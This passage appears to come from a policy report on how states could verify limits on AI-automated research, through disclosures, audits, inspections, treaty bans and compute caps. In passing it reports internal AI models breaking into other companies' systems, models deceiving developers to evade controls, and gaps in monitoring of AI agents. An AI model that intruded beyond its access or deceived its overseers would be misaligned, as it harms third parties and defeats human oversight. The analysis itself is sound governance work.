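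The biggest difference is that an AI company can often use a better algorithm on every chip it already owns, so s in the breakout formula can rise for all the machines at once. When Iranian engineers learned to build a better centrifuge, the 5,060 old ones worked no faster. Iran had to make new rotors, then assemble and install new machines, and inspectors could watch for each step. Better AI software doesn't require a new part like the rotor, so a monitoring system copied from the Iranian one could count chips perfectly and still miss the acceleration.

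The ABM Treaty's line between laboratory research and field testing made some sense because a space laser eventually had to be tested outside the laboratory. AI research has no such stage, since a research agent can design, test and use an improvement inside the same data centre.

Commercial use makes this harder. Nobody was selling missile defences to the public in 1972, so no company lost customers when developing them was banned. AI companies earn money from the same models that help with their research, and they would lose sales if a rule kept those models from improving. Of the three cases, biology comes closest to this mix of commercial and dangerous work, and negotiators there gave up on both research limits and verification. Vaynman and Volpe's argument that AI lies in a dead zone for arms control applies fully here.

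The Iran agreement was also one-sided, since inspectors watched Iran's programme closely while the other governments accepted no matching limits on their own enrichment. An agreement between the United States and China would presumably have to bind both. Each would then have to open its leading companies to inspection by the other, or by inspectors both could trust, and neither could offer the other an incentive as simple as an end to UN sanctions.

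Because of these objections, the Iranian case is a much better guide to setting a goal than to checking compliance. Insiders might expose violations of an AI agreement more easily than they did in the Soviet case. The best evidence against the Soviet programme came from people inside it, who had to defect to be heard. Employees of American AI companies change jobs often, and some have criticised their employers in public. A secret effort to speed up research would be hard to hide from all of them, although one that relied mainly on AI agents would need fewer people to know.

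## Disclosures about AI research agents used inside companies

A company gives up much less by describing how it uses research agents than by accepting a limit on them, because it can still run as many agents as it likes. Researchers have drawn up detailed lists of what companies should report, and these cover the speed of research fairly well. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have adopted or proposed rules on internal use, but these mostly deal with accidents and dangerous abilities, and the resulting reports go to the public or to domestic authorities.

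### What companies would report

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress sorted the information it wanted into five categories:

1. General capabilities and the science of AI, such as how well internal systems handle long or messy tasks, and how much recent progress came from data, algorithms or compute.
2. Skill at AI research in particular, from debugging code to setting a team's direction.
3. The company's own use of AI in research, including staffing, the tasks it delegates and how often people review the results.
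4. How the company manages the risks of automated research, and any incidents.
5. Behaviour specifications, the documents that set out the values and rules a developer wants its model to follow.

The first three categories bear on speed. The institute wants companies to publish that information voluntarily and would reserve legal requirements for the other two categories. A worried rival would therefore rely on the figures that companies could most easily stop publishing.

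Toner and colleagues rated possible indicators by how easy they are to collect and how much they would reveal. Three scored well on both: the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, the pace of improvement in training methods, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. The group rated the gap between internal and public models as easy to report but not especially valuable. But the group was trying to forecast automation, and a rival government would probably care more about that gap because it shows what capabilities a company already has.

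Some company figures would lag behind automation. For example, a company might sideline its human researchers well before its hiring changed. Tests of models' research skills can give earlier notice, since models usually gain an ability before companies use it.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for the numbers missing from their growth model. The biggest gaps are the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the division of research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models. They use spending to estimate how fast total research effort is growing:

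growth in effort = sum of (share of spending × growth of that input)

A hundredfold rise in the use of agents, like the one OpenAI announced in July 2026, is hard to interpret without knowing agents' share of the research budget. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on agents. In a year its staff doubles, its experiments triple and its use of agents grows a hundredfold. If the shares are treated as constant, the logarithm of growth in total effort is the sum of each input's log growth multiplied by its budget share. That is 0.3 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln 100, or about 1.33, so effort has grown 3.8-fold. If agents took only 1% of the budget, with the rest divided in the same proportions, effort would have grown 2.7-fold.

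The agents' share of research spending also affects how much research speeds up when AI improves. In the same model, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about as much as 15–30% more compute for running research agents. Multiplying that range by the agents' share of spending gives the rise in total research effort. To reach the 15% per point needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, agents would have to account for at least half of research spending. The 15–30% range comes from a 2023 study that Cunningham and his co-authors consider out of date, so one half is not a firm danger line. But a company that reported the share climbing from 5% to 40% would give its rivals a useful warning.

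They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would help very little, compute is probably the bottleneck.

### Measuring how fast a company could move next

The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one shows how much capability it is holding in reserve. An evaluator could measure the gap by running the same tests on both models on the same day. If the internal model scored 3 points higher and the company's models had been gaining 12 points a year, the gap would be equal to three months of progress. A rival would want regular updates, because a rise from one month to five would suggest that the company had started holding back its best systems.

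Deciding which internal model counts is harder. A company always has half-trained models and experimental versions, and could honestly test last month's model while a better one was finishing training. The simplest rule would cover every model that does research for the company, from its first day of use.

The share of experiments designed by AI shows how far a company trusts its agents' judgement, which was still their main weakness in 2026. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring this share by compute, which can give a very different figure from counting experiments. Suppose agents design 900 small experiments that use 10 chip-hours each, and people design 100 large ones that use 1,000 each. AI has designed 90% of the experiments but controls only 8% of the compute. If AI's share of compute rose quickly, the company would be letting agents make decisions about large amounts of compute. Someone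 would still have to define "designed by AI", since a researcher often sets a broad goal and leaves the agent to choose the tests.

The figures on human review are the easiest of these to misread. A company could report the fraction of agents' work that a person examined before it took effect, how long each review lasted, and how long agents typically ran without intervention. Without the time per review, readers could not distinguish a manager who approved each piece of work in ten seconds from one who spent an hour on it.

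Frequent human review of AI research agents can reassure a rival, but it can also hide how much faster the agents could work without it. Suppose an agent takes one hour to run an experiment and then waits three hours for a person to approve the next one. It completes six experiments a day, but could complete 24 on the same chips if the company dropped the review. A rival should therefore ask how long agents spend waiting as well as how often people check them.

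In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) consider most of a company's internal research and engineering automated once it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. When OpenAI's researchers were asked how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40%, slightly short of that threshold. Their answers were guesses, but a company could ask the same question every quarter with very little effort.

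### Laws and bills on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the legal text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is a risk that developing, using or deploying a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so faster research would not count by itself.

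New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks that cover internal models. According to the Institute for Progress, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to reveal that its internal models had broken into other companies' systems in July 2026.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI send safety reports to the EU's AI Office. Toner and colleagues find that the code does little to show how far AI research is automated. They also warn that the EU's AI Act may not cover internal deployments outside the EU.

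Two American bills would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan jointly led the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July. As introduced, it would have required developers to publish how they weigh risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the commerce secretary could also have suspended internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

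Some incidents would have counted even if they caused no harm. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* gives as examples a stolen model, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and a loss of control. OpenAI's July incident would presumably have counted. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* as the least prescriptive of three major proposals before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards.

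The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering a capability jump. It would require a report on an internal model that has "demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The bill adds "when unprompted", so a company might argue that a model was exempt because staff had told it to do the research. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, and the Commerce Department would decide which models the rules covered.

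China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there, so they would not require a company such as DeepSeek to report on its internal research agents. Chinese officials may learn about such work informally, but these rules create no report on it that a foreign government could request.

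| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers on internal use | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public gets the framework, California's emergency office the summaries |
| RAISE Act | Enacted | Risk framework | The public |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Safety reports, with little on automated research | The EU's AI Office |
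| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, since revised | Risk framework, risk summaries and serious incidents | The public gets the framework, the Commerce Department the rest |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Dangerous activity, including the ability to automate AI research | The Commerce Department, then congressional leaders in the gravest cases |

None of these rules would produce regular figures on the speed of research. A company whose research became ten times faster without an accident might have little to report under most of them. Even the AI Incident Reporting Act would reveal only that a model had crossed a threshold, not how quickly its successors were improving.

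### How a foreign government could learn anything

A foreign government can read whatever companies publish, but companies may leave out the most useful parts. A discussion draft that the Office of Rep. Trahan summarised in June 2026 would have let developers remove trade secrets and national security information from their public reports. A company could plausibly classify the details of its research agents as either.

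Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their business to investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Foreign officials have more reason to trust a figure in such a filing than one in a blog post, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

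A rival would learn what is in confidential reports only if the home government shared some of it or someone leaked or stole the reports. Toner and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to the government and general information to the public. Governments could also exchange information. The United States and China might each collect the same figures from their own companies and trade broad ranges, for example, that no company's internal models were more than four months ahead of its public ones. They could do this without handing over company documents, but each would have to trust the other's summary.

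The domestic half of this arrangement has some support in both countries. Clymer and Duan's paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. Governments could learn more by testing internal models continuously and interviewing technical staff. The paper does not propose that governments share what they learn with each other.

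### Checking what companies report

Most of the evidence would come from a company's own records. The software that assigns work to chips can log who started an experiment and how much compute it used, and code archives show who wrote and approved each change. An auditor could read the instructions behind 50 logged experiments chosen at random. If the company had mislabelled a tenth of its logged experiments, the sample would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one mislabelled experiment. But it would miss any experiments the company never logged. Records can also be incomplete unintentionally. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents had gaps.

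Government officials working inside the company might notice what the records leave out. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to place staff in leading companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would embed government evaluators to test models before both internal and public use. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three proposals but note that most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

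American officials stationed inside AI companies would help Washington vouch for those companies, because it would no longer depend entirely on what the companies chose to reveal. Their presence might also make Beijing more suspicious, because the companies would look even more closely tied to the state.

Outside evaluators are more independent of the government but usually less independent of the company that pays them. The July FRONTIER Act would have had congressional auditors report every year on whether the organisations that checked AI companies remained independent of the industry.

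American companies have promised to bring in outside auditors without a law requiring it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to internal controls, outside audits and reviews by independent board committees. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it.

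In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The "key areas" that the internal controls must monitor had not been fully defined either, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The auditors could check the figures a rival state wants if the final definition includes automated research, but the audits will reveal little about the speed of progress if it covers only safety incidents.

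Employees can expose a false report that auditors have missed. SB 53 protects employees who report work that they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. Most other whistleblower protections centre on illegal conduct, as Toner and colleagues point out, so they may not cover an employee who reveals that a company has made its research ten times faster, which is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to reports about dangers to public safety or national security.

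Legal protection may not be enough if employees think they will lose their jobs for raising concerns. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, but the three dispute that account. A foreign government also might not learn of a problem that an employee reported through official channels, because the complaint would go to American authorities.

### Whether disclosure would give away methods

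Companies can fairly object that competitors would learn from their reports. The Institute for Progress replies that the leading companies in both countries probably already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing them would not change the balance. For facts about a particular company, it argues that the public interest outweighs commercial secrecy, although it would keep some breakthroughs out of public reports.

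This reply works well for measures of speed. A competitor told that AI had designed 40% of a company's experiments would still not know the results. The reply is weaker for other items on the institute's list, such as training data and a breakdown of where recent progress came from. If a company revealed that most of its gains came from one stage of training, competitors would know to focus on that stage. A government trying to reassure a rival could leave those items out.

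### Whether companies would report selectively

Fixing in advance what companies report, and when, would leave them less room to pick flattering figures. But participants in the Georgetown workshop who had worked in government spoke well of the information companies gave them informally. Strict legal duties might give company lawyers more control over what officials hear, and could lock in metrics that soon go out of date. A sensible compromise would be to require a few core figures by law and let companies share the rest informally.

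Investors may reward a company for seeming fast, while regulators and foreign governments would be calmer if it seemed slow. If all of them received the same audited figure, the company would risk alarming governments by overstating its speed and disappointing investors by understating it.

### Whether disclosure would frighten a rival

The earlier two-period example shows when honest bad news could do harm. If war would do little damage, the declining state fights only when it thinks a dangerous rise is more than 60% likely. Suppose it initially puts the likelihood at 50%. It then doesn't fight if the other state reveals nothing. But a full and believable disclosure has a 50% chance of being bad news, which would lead the declining state to fight, so disclosure raises the chance of war from zero to 50%.

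Now suppose the declining state initially puts the chance of bad news at 70%. Without disclosure it fights, but a believable report has a 30% chance of bringing good news and preserving peace. Disclosure therefore helps most when a rival is already frightened enough to fight, and can be harmful when it is only moderately worried.

Keeping quiet may not remain an option, however. A state whose research is not accelerating has a strong reason to prove it, because it could then avoid concessions it would otherwise make to keep the peace. Once such states start publishing evidence, a rival will take any other state's silence as a sign that its research is accelerating.

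The example also gives the declining state only two choices, to fight or to accept whatever comes. A real government that learned of an acceleration early, when the gap was still a few weeks, could strengthen its computer defences, speed up its own research or demand talks. If the disclosing state's figures show that research is speeding up, it can announce them together with an offer to slow down, which gives the rival a better option than attacking.

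## Limits on recursive self-improvement

A state that offers to slow down has to specify what it would stop doing. Since 2024, scientists, companies and legislators have proposed limits ranging from a voluntary rule requiring human approval to a treaty banning some AI research. Most of these proposals are meant to prevent accidents or loss of control, so any reassurance for a rival state would be a side effect.

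### Human approval and voluntary safeguards

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing that March, proposed that AI systems should never be able to "copy or improve" themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a company could not avoid it by renaming the successor. The statement is not binding, but senior Chinese officials who met the scientists were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

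A developer could comply with this rule by building a model that lacks the skill to improve itself, or by putting a skilled model behind controls. A rival should find the second much less reassuring, because the developer could remove the controls in an afternoon. The statement also doesn't specify how often people must give approval or how much they must understand. If a large training run takes three months, one approval per run might be enough, provided someone also did enough work to count as "assistance".

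Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. They recommended four safeguards rather than sharper criteria. Developers should keep understanding how their systems are trained and tested as agents take over the work, and should be able to detect agents misusing large amounts of compute. They should also warn their home governments of catastrophic risks and protect their software against theft by people or AI systems. These safeguards would not limit how fast a company could automate its research.

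The first two safeguards should be ready by the time agents automate most of a company's research. The other two are due later, by the time agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little compute and help from only a few people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

This second threshold is close to what a rival state fears, but a company would have to predict when its agents were about to cross it. "Little compute" is also defined generously, as anything under 100 times what frontier developers use for training. If a frontier run took 100,000 chips for three months, the limit would equal 2.5 million chips running for a year. The group calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

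### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three AI companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, as Clymer and colleagues quote it, covers the misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress".

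OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its safety policy, the company will pause development until it has better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought OpenAI might have reached that tier in July 2026, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

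These thresholds offer a rival state little reassurance, because the company that would have to stop also judges whether it has crossed them and can rewrite the policy. A company that stops alone also loses ground to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as common to all the leading American developers.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

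On 28 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face incident became public, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and it had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

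The letter does not define automated AI development or suggest how fast would be too fast. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text, defends this vagueness because it let people sign despite disagreeing about whether or when a slowdown will be necessary. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. By the evening of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

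Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the letter far too soft. He objected that it treats the danger as manageable with better security and oversight, when he expects neither to restrain a superintelligent system that is improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understates the risk but doubted that a blunter one would have attracted these signatures.

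### The if-then version of pacing

The Institute for Progress complained in August 2026 that "pacing" could mean almost anything, and proposed a definition. Under its definition, experts would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications or making AI systems safer.

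The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write guidelines in advance on the thresholds, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to move resources without bankrupting anyone. Crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider acting. The institute does not think the current level of automation justifies a slowdown, and it expects that paced research could still be much faster than today's.

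A limit well above today's speed could still reassure a rival. In the opening example, a state with a six-month lead worked ten times as fast as its rival for half a year and finished five years ahead. If a limit held it to three times today's speed while the rival stayed at today's pace, it would finish 18 months ahead. If the rival could also reach the limit, the lead would remain at six months of today's progress. A rival might therefore care more about whether it can keep up with a leader working at the limit than about how low the limit is.

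The main weakness for reassurance is that a company could return the chips to research at short notice.

### A legal limit on the speed of improvement

The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined in November 2026, would go further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the US government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) focuses more on other parts of the plan, including fines and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text.

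A growth limit is harder to apply than a road speed limit because a model's abilities increase in steps. Suppose regulators allow scores on an agreed test to rise by 12 points a year, or one a month, and a company finishes a model that scores 5 points more than its last. The improvement has already happened, but regulators could still make the company wait five months before using the new model for research. The delay would interrupt the loop at the point where a better model starts helping to build the next one.

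This would work only if regulators could trust the score, and a company in a hurry would want its new model to score badly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposed federal framework for depending on measurements that do not exist. It pointed out that there is no agreed test for recursive self-improvement, and that the framework left CAISI to develop one later with the companies it would be measuring.

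### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest proposal, which is to ban the research itself. It contains a full draft treaty, written for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The halt might last for decades.

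Article VIII restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". This includes work on much better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods designed to avoid monitoring, and the design of better AI chips. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or a robot for a particular task, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. An international body would sort restricted research into work that inspectors monitor and work that is prohibited. States would have to stop anyone on their territory from doing prohibited research, and could not help others do it through funding, teaching or publication.

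The treaty also caps the size of training runs, but Scher and colleagues argue that the cap could not last without a research ban. As algorithms improved, ordinary home computers might eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in leaps, as it did with the transformer, and the next leap might come with little warning.

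American law has some precedent for a ban on AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out alone. It is still unclear whether this is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. A 1979 case against a publication that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it. A ban on AI research would raise the question again for a field with far more people and money.

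Timing may be a bigger problem. The draft concentrates on preventing new models from being trained. It says that the models existing in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. It warns that once models can do this, governments would have to police how people use them, which would be more invasive and might prove impossible. By late 2026, research agents were already doing much of the engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would have to police use from the start.

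### Four cases

These proposals draw the line in different places, and each would treat ordinary research differently.

| Definition | Coding assistant | Agent running experiments that people designed | Agent choosing its own experiments | System training its successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear if a person approved only the general goal | Forbidden unless people approve and help |
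| Clymer and colleagues: most research automated | Possibly crossed | Possibly crossed | Probably crossed if widely used | Almost certainly crossed |
| Clymer and colleagues: catastrophic capabilities within about a year | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed only if progress could be that fast and need little human help | Crossed only if its successors could become that dangerous that quickly |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Restricted if it helps greatly improve general-purpose AI | Same test | Same test | Almost certainly restricted for general-purpose AI |

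The Beijing statement's limit depends on what people do, so the same agent doing the same work could become illegal if its supervisor stopped reading its plans. Clymer and colleagues' threshold of automating most research depends on how much a company relies on its agents, so even a coding assistant could cross it. The treaty restricts research by subject, so a person could break it without using AI.

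The table omits the if-then version of pacing because nobody has set its thresholds. It also omits a growth limit, which would apply to any of the four cases only if that case produced improvement above the permitted rate. "Pacing the Frontier" does not give a definition that could be applied to the cases.

The four cases also overlap in practice. In a single day, an agent might write code, run the tests a researcher asked for, try two more of its own, and generate examples for training the next model. Clymer and colleagues describe one possible feedback loop in which a model produces training data, learns from it, and produces better data. Companies already train models on material that other models generated, so a broad ban on AI helping to build AI would stop much of their normal work. A ban on full automation alone would allow almost everything until no humans were left in the process,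 and by then research might already be many times faster.

Rules about the human role in AI research look like the weakest choice for a state trying to calm a rival. They may help prevent accidents, but a company could drop human review overnight. A compulsory delay before a new model starts doing research would slow progress more directly, but the rival would still need to know that the model was idle during that time.

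### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

In June 2026, Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, published a catalogue of 28 mechanisms that could help governments enforce restrictions on AI research. The catalogue does not specify which research to restrict. The mechanisms fall into four groups.

Eight measures are aimed at secret projects. Paying and protecting whistleblowers is probably the most promising. The US securities regulator gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for an informant's family, and governments could set this up quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a legal model for international inspections at short notice. It lets a member demand one at any site in another member's territory, but no state has ever used that right.

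Another twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. In one, an AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only whether it had found prohibited work. No foreign official would see the company's methods, which could ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspection reveals too much. Companies already use AI to look for bugs in code. But inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted everything and that nobody could fool the system.

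Human auditors are a more familiar option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper option is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way, but Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent cheat.

The third group has five mechanisms for checking how declared chips are used. Inspectors could examine each large training run for important methods that were unknown before the agreement. A secret project might discover such a method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a much larger cluster to exploit it, and this check would keep the method off monitored chips. Inspectors could also use software to screen what AI models are working on. Companies already screen their own models for dangerous requests, but they have no good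 way to prove to an outsider that the screening covers everything. Most of the mechanisms in this group need substantial technical work before they can be used.

The last three mechanisms are meant to keep research-capable AI, and the methods behind it, from being developed or spreading. An agreement might, for example, limit code to 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research. Such limits would come late, given what existing models can do. Tests also cannot establish the full extent of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that the model was harmless.

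Scher remains uncertain how well these methods would work. Whistleblower schemes, interviews, signed statements and ordinary intelligence gathering could start soon, but the automated methods that would reveal the most about a declared company are less developed.

### Violations that would probably go unnoticed

Outsiders would probably miss small experiments on undeclared chips, since no known method can find every small cluster. They could also miss AI agents working through research ideas in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. A secret project used to need both chips and scarce experts, any of whom might reveal it, but it needs only the chips if agents can do the research.

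Some violations could happen inside a declared company. Improvements in training data are hard to recognise as banned research because nobody has a good way to define them. Records of human approval would not show whether anyone had thought about the decision. Inspectors would be more likely to notice a large training run that used a new method, or a public model much better than the rules should have allowed.

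Scher guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Suppose fully automated research would improve efficiency thirtyfold a year, and a secret project kept a tenth of that research effort. Whitfill and Wu's equation implies that the project's efficiency would initially multiply by about 1.4 a year if research divides perfectly among workers (λ = 1). If research divides poorly (λ = 0.5), a small project wastes less effort, and efficiency would grow almost threefold a year, roughly as fast as Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the recent pace. A ban could therefore remove most of the feared acceleration and still allow a secret project to improve while everyone else made no progress.

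### The case for preparing now

Supporters of limits mostly argue for preparing in advance, because the necessary tools take time to build and a crisis might leave no time to build them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", noted that many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years. Delay also makes verification harder, since AI agents are replacing the human researchers whom inspectors could interview.

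The Institute for Progress also warns that if automated research caused serious harm and nobody had a plan, frightened politicians might impose a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres. A ban would slow research, but it would also stop people from using AI for other purposes. The institute prefers preparations that would be worth having even if the danger never appeared, and better testing and verification technology could meet that standard.

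This is a strong argument for building the tools but a much weaker one for using them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many who signed the letter do not want a pause.

### Lost benefits, cheating and locking in the leader

Slower AI research could mean later cures and slower economic growth. Supporters of pacing can reasonably reply that chips taken from research could bring existing AI to more people. The objection is stronger against the draft treaty, which would rule out more capable general AI for as long as it lasted. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with losses to industry and a risk that governments would abuse their powers to monitor research. They think the danger of human extinction outweighs these harms, so the case for the treaty depends largely on how likely one thinks extinction is.

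Cheating is the harder objection for a state whose main concern is its rival. By the draft's estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. An American government that obeyed a treaty while China secretly broke it might therefore lose its lead before it discovered the violation, and China has the same worry about the United States. Finke assumes that neither side could shut down the other's chips. If so, the main reason to comply would be the damage that cheating does to a state's reputation, which may matter little to a state that could gain a decisive military advantage.

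Limits could also preserve the leader's position. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If both countries stopped improving, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Yet Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. Whether China or the United States has more reason to worry depends partly on whether the agreement also stops China from copying existing American methods. If China could keep copying them, the gap would close.

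Chinese officials would also notice that the Institute for Progress report recommending pacing also recommends tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. That may make sense as American strategy, but Beijing could easily conclude that the United States wanted to get further ahead and then propose limits on the pace of AI development.

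Smaller companies have a similar worry about larger ones. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Willison, they warned that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and leave critical technology in few hands. A limit that only the biggest developers could afford to comply with would have the same effect, though the letter came out four days before "Pacing the Frontier" and was not a response to it.

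Ending a limit could also be dangerous. Finke points out that if companies expected a limit to expire on a fixed date, they could prepare to expand their research the moment it did. A rival would then face the capability jump it had feared, only later. Finke would relax the limit gradually as the risks fell, but the states would first have to agree on how to tell whether the risks had fallen.

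## Caps on computing power reserved for automated research

Recursive self-improvement is hard to define, so a state might prefer to limit something it can count. It could declare how many chips its companies use to run research agents and their experiments, and promise to keep that number below a ceiling. The companies could still use their other chips to serve customers.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends a similar measure, minimum compute allocations that the US government would adjust as models improve. Companies that had to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers or safety research would have less left for making models more capable. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, and want governments to work out with their operators how to pause particular workloads.

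### How companies divide their compute

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes three uses of a company's compute: serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. No law makes American companies publish the split, though the Institute for Progress has asked them to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how restraint agreements could work, assumes that a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety, leaving 45% for customers.

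Estimates of how much research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs vary widely. The press report that Whitfill and Wu used implies that experiments took a quarter of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, whereas the later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is 90%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training, since many experiments involve training a model.

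The difference between the two estimates would matter a great deal to a negotiator. If a company with 100,000 chips used half of them for research and training, experiments would occupy 12,500 chips on the first estimate and 45,000 on the second. A cap of 20,000 would have no effect under the first estimate but would cut the number of chips used for experiments by more than half under the second. Both estimates also describe 2024, before OpenAI increased the share of its research compute going to AI coding work a hundredfold.

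### What a 20% cap would allow

Suppose a site's owner declares 100,000 chips and promises to use at most 20% of them, or 20,000, for automated research. If better software halves every six months the number of chips each agent needs, the same 20,000 chips will run four times as many agents after a year. To keep the number of agents constant, the cap would have to fall to 5,000 chips.

The number of chips allowed under a percentage cap also rises as the site grows. If the owner doubled the site's chips every six months, 20% of the site would be 80,000 chips after a year. Combined with the software gains, this would let the owner run 16 times as many agents without breaking its promise.

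The equation in *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how much different caps might slow research:

speed of progress ∝ P × √C

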